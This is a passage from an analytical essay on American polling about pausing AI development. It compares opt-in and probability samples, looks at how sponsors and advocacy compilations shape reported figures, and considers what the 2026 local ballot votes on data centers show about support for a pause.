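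AI matters to perhaps a third of the public and is the top issue for very few. People can still hold firm opinions about AI while caring more about grocery prices. In Verasight's 2025 poll, the 36% who strongly favored a conditional pause outnumbered all of its opponents by more than two to one. But politicians can more safely ignore opinions that decide few votes, and people who rarely think about a subject have had few chances to test their views against objections.

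### Who was asked

Pollsters select the people in a probability sample at random, while people sign themselves up for opt-in panels, usually for small payments. Weighting can't fully correct for this self-selection, and it can't fix careless answers.

Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked its probability panel the same question. The opt-in figure came from an Economist/YouGov poll in December 2023, so YouGov's panel, which also supplied respondents for several of the pause polls, can produce this kind of error.

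Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If the true figure is 3% and some respondents agreed with anything just to finish, about 17.5% of the young sample must have done so to bring the total to 20%, almost seven times the true figure. In a pause poll with true support of 57%, the same share of careless respondents would raise the result to about 65% if they all chose "support" and lower it to 56% if they chose support or opposition at random. An eight-point error is serious, but in this example most people support a pause with or without it.

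Errors of that size are not unusual. In 2023, Pew researchers compared several online samples with reliable benchmarks, many of them from government surveys. They found that opt-in samples were about half as accurate as probability panels and typically off by around 6 points.

| Poll | Sample | Published by | In favor of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April–June 2023 | Opt-in panel | YouGov | 56–69% |
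| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Opt-in (Prolific) | A think tank that works on AI risk, among other causes | 51% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Opt-in (Prolific) | A nonprofit that warns of AI risk | 24% before a news item, 39% after |
| Verasight, 2025 | Panel recruited partly at random, partly online | Verasight | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Probably opt-in | The organization behind the pause letter | 64% |
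| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Opt-in panels | A group that favors caution | 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Probably opt-in, its usual method | A progressive polling group | 68% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Random phone numbers | A university | 30%, with a slowdown also on offer |

Of these polls, only Quinnipiac's clearly used a full probability sample, and it let people choose a slowdown, so there is no good probability-sample estimate of how many Americans would say yes to a simple question about a pause. Every majority in the table comes from an opt-in or mixed panel.

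Quinnipiac's probability sample probably showed 30% support rather than a majority because of the answers on offer, not the sampling method. The AI Policy Institute's opt-in respondents gave an even lower figure when standards were the alternative. On the speed of AI, Pew's probability panel and YouGov's opt-in panel agreed within 2 points. Random selection also has limits, since most people presumably don't pick up when Quinnipiac calls. If a probability poll repeated YouGov's shortest question, a result within about 10 points of 57% would be plausible, but one below 40% would be surprising.

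### Who paid

Groups that want restrictions on AI published about half of the polls in the table. Their questions deserve a close reading, but sponsorship doesn't predict the results. YouGov, which had no obvious stake in the matter, published the highest figure, and the AI Policy Institute, which argues for safety standards, published the lowest, 21%. That low figure doesn't quite go against the institute's interests, because respondents to the same question preferred safety standards by a wide margin.

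A sponsor gains little by running the same poll repeatedly and publishing only the highest result. If true support is 57% and each poll typically misses by 2 points, the highest of five polls will average about 59%. Choosing which question to publish can change the reported figure much more. The AI Policy Institute could have published only the 63% or only the 21% without lying. It published both, along with the full questionnaire, so outsiders can see how much the choice of question mattered.

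Selection also happens after polling, when advocates compile other people's polls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the consumer advocacy group's April memo for lawmakers, has 24 entries. Five come from the AI Policy Institute, more than from any other pollster. Several others come from Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac, so the evidence is not all partisan, but Public Citizen's interpretation of it and omissions from it are a problem.

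The memo opens by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". None of the 24 entries shows this. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's 64% for an immediate pause, which Public Citizen rounds up to two thirds. The headline for that entry is the 73% who support slow, heavily regulated development, a position that accepts development.

Public Citizen's omissions are more instructive, because readers can't see them. It reports Gallup's finding that 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but not that 79% in the same poll considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. It reports the 64% support for a pause but omits the AI Policy Institute's January 2026 result, in which 64% chose standards and 22% chose a temporary ban. It also leaves out Public First's 2024 poll, in which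 more people chose staying at the technological frontier than developing AI responsibly.

Sponsors on the other side can shape results in the same ways. But in America's New Majority Project's poll, limits on AI won by 50% to 33%, even after questions about China. The Public Citizen memo also lists a February 2026 poll from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. In that poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Neither poll asked about a pause, but both sponsors had little reason to look for caution, so their wording probably didn't create it.

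Supporters of restrictions can also answer doubts about sponsorship by pointing to pollsters with no position on AI. All five surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive views. This is convincing evidence that Americans are cautious about AI, but weaker evidence that they want a pause, because CBS News and Quinnipiac, which are also independent, both found that slowing AI down was more popular than stopping it.

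### When people voted

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. (CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), but these 13 were the opposite.)

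That mix makes the results more informative, because agreement bias can't explain them. To get limits, voters had to vote yes in some places and no in others, and they did both. In Illinois, they approved two nonbinding statements against data centers and rejected five in favor of them.

The votes also fit the polls, so at least on this subject, people who tell pollsters they are opposed appear to mean it. Annenberg found 61% opposed to new data centers in their area that summer, and Quinnipiac found 72% opposed to an AI data center in their community in September. In Ohio, where voters decided 21 of the measures, a Bowling Green State University poll found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

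The votes are still weak evidence about a pause on AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, stresses energy bills and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. A warehouse with the same noise and the same effect on electric bills might have lost too. A town that votes no gives up only its own share of the jobs and tax revenue, and its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, while a pause would stop the development of more powerful systems for everybody.

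The towns were not a random sample of the country either. Many of the measures were on the ballot because a developer had proposed a project or residents had organized against one. The 41 measures also weren't all independent tests, since four were rezoning questions in one town, Wilmington, Ohio.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 30% chose a stop to AI development, so at least 42% opposed the data center without choosing a stop. Some voters may still have seen a local ban as a way to slow AI down, and it would if enough towns refused data centers.
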